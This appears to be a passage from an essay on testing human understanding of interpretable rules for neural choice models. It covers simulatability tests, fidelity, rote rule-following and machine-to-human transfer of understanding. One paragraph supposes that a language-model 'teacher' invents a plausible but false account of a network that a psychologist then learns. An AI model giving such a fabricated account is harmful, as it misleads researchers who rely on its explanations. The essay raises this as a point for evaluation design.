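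A test with only numerical cases can miss this difference. The researcher can add questions without numbers, such as "If all the payoffs grew tenfold, would the pick change?", and ask readers to answer them without a calculator.

*Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a review of de Regt's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that the criterion is only a sufficient condition, so people who can't see a theory's consequences in this way might still understand it in another. The review also questions whether an explanation provides understanding just because it rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is consistent, since a made-up story could meet all three conditions. This is another reason to measure fidelity separately.

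### Following a rule by rote

A clerk who knows nothing about decisions could get a perfect score on a simulatability test of prospect theory by filling in a worksheet of its ten steps. Philosophers widely agree that a person can memorize a correct explanation without understanding it, because they can't reason with it. The same seems true of a memorized procedure, so a perfect score may reflect only careful arithmetic.

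Changing the inputs may not distinguish the clerk from a reader who understands the rule. If the sure amount rises from $40 to $45, the clerk can fill in the worksheet again and get the right answer. The reader who understands the rule doesn't need to recalculate, because prospect theory already predicted the choice of the sure $40, and a larger sure amount can only strengthen that preference. The researcher can therefore take away the worksheet before asking about the change, or record whether readers recalculate.

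Questions without numbers are harder because the clerk has nothing to enter in the worksheet. The clerk could still make up some payoffs, multiply them by ten, and find that the pick never changes. But the clerk would then have discovered something about how the theory works and would no longer just be following instructions.

The clerk would also fail questions about why the rule holds, but so could readers who understand the rule, because the formula doesn't contain the reasons people choose as they do. A fairer question is why the rule gave a particular output, and the researcher should ask it about a new case so that readers can't recite a memorized answer.

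The objection is therefore strong against a test that consists only of forward simulation with a worksheet, but much weaker if readers also have to answer altered and number-free questions and explain new outputs. Someone might still object that a clerk who could do all this lacks an inner grasp of the rule. Ylikoski answers that people judge someone's understanding by what the person can do, not by guessing at what is in the person's mind.

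### Theories that experts can't run in their heads

A strict test would fail many scientists on their own theories. In *Why are Formal Models Useful in Psychology?*, Hintzman recalls writing a computer model of how people learn pairs of items. Hintzman repeatedly changed the program to get a particular result, but it did something else. One researcher's recollection doesn't show how often models surprise their builders, but the computing pioneer Alan Turing described a similar experience. He wrote that "machines take me by surprise with great frequency" and blamed his hurried calculations.

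Entire fields can misjudge what a theory predicts. In some experiments, people learned to sort examples into categories and later classified a category's most typical member, which they had never seen, better than the examples they had studied. A simple model that stores only the examples produces the same result, but the standard interpretation, which Hintzman once accepted, was that people store a summary of the category.

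Hintzman attributes such mistakes partly to the limits of working memory and the difficulty of tracking several changing quantities, so it is reasonable to let readers use a calculator or take notes. Ylikoski points out that scientists rely heavily on diagrams, equations and other external aids. A test that forbids these aids measures something scientists seldom have to do.

De Regt and Dieks's criterion requires only qualitative predictions. This is another reply to the objection, but an incomplete one, because the results that Hintzman and other psychologists failed to foresee were often qualitative too. It is more plausible that these psychologists understood their models only in part. Hintzman also thinks that experience with several models helps people anticipate how new combinations of assumptions will behave.

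Hintzman does not accept every model that a computer can run, because some become so unwieldy that nobody can tell why they succeed or fail, which defeats the purpose of building them. After a low score, it makes sense to test new readers with a calculator and more time. If they do much better, the arithmetic was probably the obstacle; otherwise, the rule may be badly written or too hard to follow.

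Readers who calculate a model's output correctly can still misread what it means. Suppose a choice model returns a probability of 0.5 for the $100 gamble. If everyone has the same 50% tendency and the attempts are independent, the probability that a person chooses the gamble at least once in two attempts is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. But if half of the people always choose the gamble and the other half never do, that probability is 0.5. Hintzman makes the same calculation for memory experiments, where researchers have repeatedly made the mistake of treating everyone as alike. A simulation test would not reveal this mistake, because the model's output is 0.5 in both cases.

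### Behavior too complex for a usable rule

Human choice may depend on so many things that any rule simple enough to use is wrong. Endress (2023) provides some support for this worry, arguing in *In defense of epicycles* that formal simplicity is a poor guide to what people find easy to learn or process. A realistic measure of complexity has to start from the operations that human minds perform, even if this makes explanations of behavior more complex.

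The epicycles in the title are the small circles that ancient astronomers added to the planets' orbits. For astronomers working with ruler and compass, combining circular motions was an efficient way to calculate where a planet would appear, and adding more circles made the predictions more accurate. Epicycles have since become a standard example of a clumsy theory.

As another example, people see more easily that a figure is symmetrical than that it consists of two identical shapes side by side. But symmetry takes an extra operation, because one shape has to be flipped as well as copied and moved.

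The length of the shortest program for a task depends on the programming language, so measuring it does not solve the problem. In a language that has both addition and multiplication, a program that multiplies can be as short as one that adds. If the language has only addition, the program that multiplies is longer because the programmer first has to define multiplication. Nobody has a complete list of the mind's basic operations, so nobody can calculate which of two rules will be simpler for a person.

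Endress does not claim that complex behavior has no usable rule, and the epicycles suggest that people can use a complicated theory if it suits their tools. But Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that nobody could make sense of a rule with a thousand conditions, even if it were well defined. They also argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability results from how people design models, and they report interpretable language models that perform as well as equivalent opaque ones. Their constraints define interpretability formally, though, so whether people could simulate such a model is a separate question.

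If nobody can find a rule that is both accurate and usable, the researcher can give readers an approximation and label it as one. According to de Regt's *Scientific understanding*, scientists frequently gain understanding from models that are highly unrealistic or even fictional.

A useful label states where the approximation works. Suppose a simple rule matches a network on 80% of gambles, while readers' unaided guesses match it on 85%. The rule looks useless. But the picture changes if the researcher splits the gambles into two equal groups:

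| Chance of winning | Rule matches the network | Unaided guess matches the network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 95% | 80% |
| More than 50% | 65% | 90% |
| All gambles | 80% | 85% |

Readers who know where the rule fails can apply it when the chance of winning is 50% or less and guess otherwise. If they apply it correctly, they will match the network on 92.5% of gambles, which is better than always using the rule or always guessing. Readers who don't know this might use the rule everywhere and do worse than if they had never seen it.

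A failed test of one rule doesn't prove that the behavior is too complex to understand. Someone may later find a better rule, or a better way to write the same one.

### Passing understanding from a machine to a person

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) ask how anyone could tell that a machine understands something. They imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment. Scientists would find it very useful, but they would still want to understand how it makes its predictions and apply the same ideas elsewhere. Psychologists would be in the same position if they had a network that predicted every choice people make between gambles.

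Krenn and colleagues propose two conditions, each sufficient for concluding that a machine has gained understanding. The first, adapted from de Regt and Dieks, is that the machine can recognize a theory's characteristic consequences without exact computation and use them in a new context. The second is that it can pass its understanding on to a human expert.

In Krenn and colleagues' test, a teacher, which may be a machine, explains a theory and its main consequences to a human student. A referee then questions the two separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations across a range of contexts, Krenn and colleagues conclude that the teacher understands the theory. They acknowledge that some results will be unclear.

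For a neural choice model, the teacher could be a language model that has studied the network's outputs, and the student could be a psychologist. The referee might ask the teacher and the student why the network takes a sure $40 over a 50% chance of $100 but not over a 90% chance, and then ask them to predict its choices on gambles that neither has seen. This demands more than forward simulation because the student has to explain the network's choices as well as predict them.

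A pass is better evidence that the student understands the rule than that the machine does. *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) questions whether a machine has to understand something itself to bring people new understanding. Metagol's rules helped students answer questions about a disguised family relation, but it would be a stretch to say that Metagol understood families. The student may also deserve some of the credit. Hills argues that being told something can be a good way to gain knowledge but is usually not a good way to gain understanding, so the student may have had to work out much of the explanation independently.

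A more direct approach is to question the machine. *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, a Brain Inspired podcast interview about understanding in machines and humans, discusses one possible measure of understanding, a benchmark that includes counterfactual questions.

The teacher and student can also agree on a wrong explanation. Krenn and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the teacher's explanation is true. If the language model invents a plausible account of the network and the psychologist learns it thoroughly, the referee may find their explanations equally good. Someone has to compare the explanation with the network's outputs to detect the error.

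### What each combination of results permits

The table below combines simulation accuracy, fidelity, and readers' ability to state the rule. Simulation accuracy is high if readers match the rule on diagnostic cases much more often than the baseline group does. Fidelity is high if the rule matches the network on both diagnostic and ordinary cases. To test whether readers can state the rule, the researcher takes it away, asks them to write it down for someone else, and checks whether their version gives the right outputs.

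High fidelity applies only to the kinds of case the researcher tested. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary translation model whose training data contains only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that responds to them might represent "doctor" or "male", and the researcher can't tell which from the training data. Similarly, if every problem in a data set offers a choice between a gamble that might pay nothing and a sure amount, "take the sure amount" and "take the option with the better worst case" always give the same answer. The researcher would need problems with two risky gambles to tell the two rules apart.

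None of the results can show that people's minds follow the rule. Hintzman cites a 1961 model in which people learn each pair of items all at once or not at all. The model had only one adjustable number and fitted many statistics from a handful of experiments remarkably well, but a wide range of evidence contradicts its basic assumption. Readers could learn to simulate such a model perfectly and still be wrong about how people learn.

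| Simulation accuracy | Fidelity | Can readers state the rule? | What the researcher can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Yes | Readers can use the rule and pass it on, and it is a good guide to the network on cases like those tested. |
| High | High | No | Readers can use a rule that describes the network well, but they may depend on having it in front of them or know part of it only tacitly. |
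| High | Low | Yes | Readers have learned the rule, but it is a poor description of the network. The researcher needs a better rule or a label that states where this one works. |
| High | Low | No | Readers can use the rule but can't pass it on, and their success is not evidence that they understand the network. |
| Low | High | Yes | Readers know the rule but can't apply it under the conditions of the test. A calculator, more time or practice may help. |
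| Low | High | No | The rule describes the network well, but readers have not learned it. The wording, the amount of work or a lack of effort could be responsible. |
| Low | Low | Yes | Readers can repeat the rule but not apply it, and applying it would not reliably predict the network. The researcher should improve the rule before testing more readers. |
| Low | Low | No | This rule has failed as a description and as an explanation, but another rule for the same network might succeed. |
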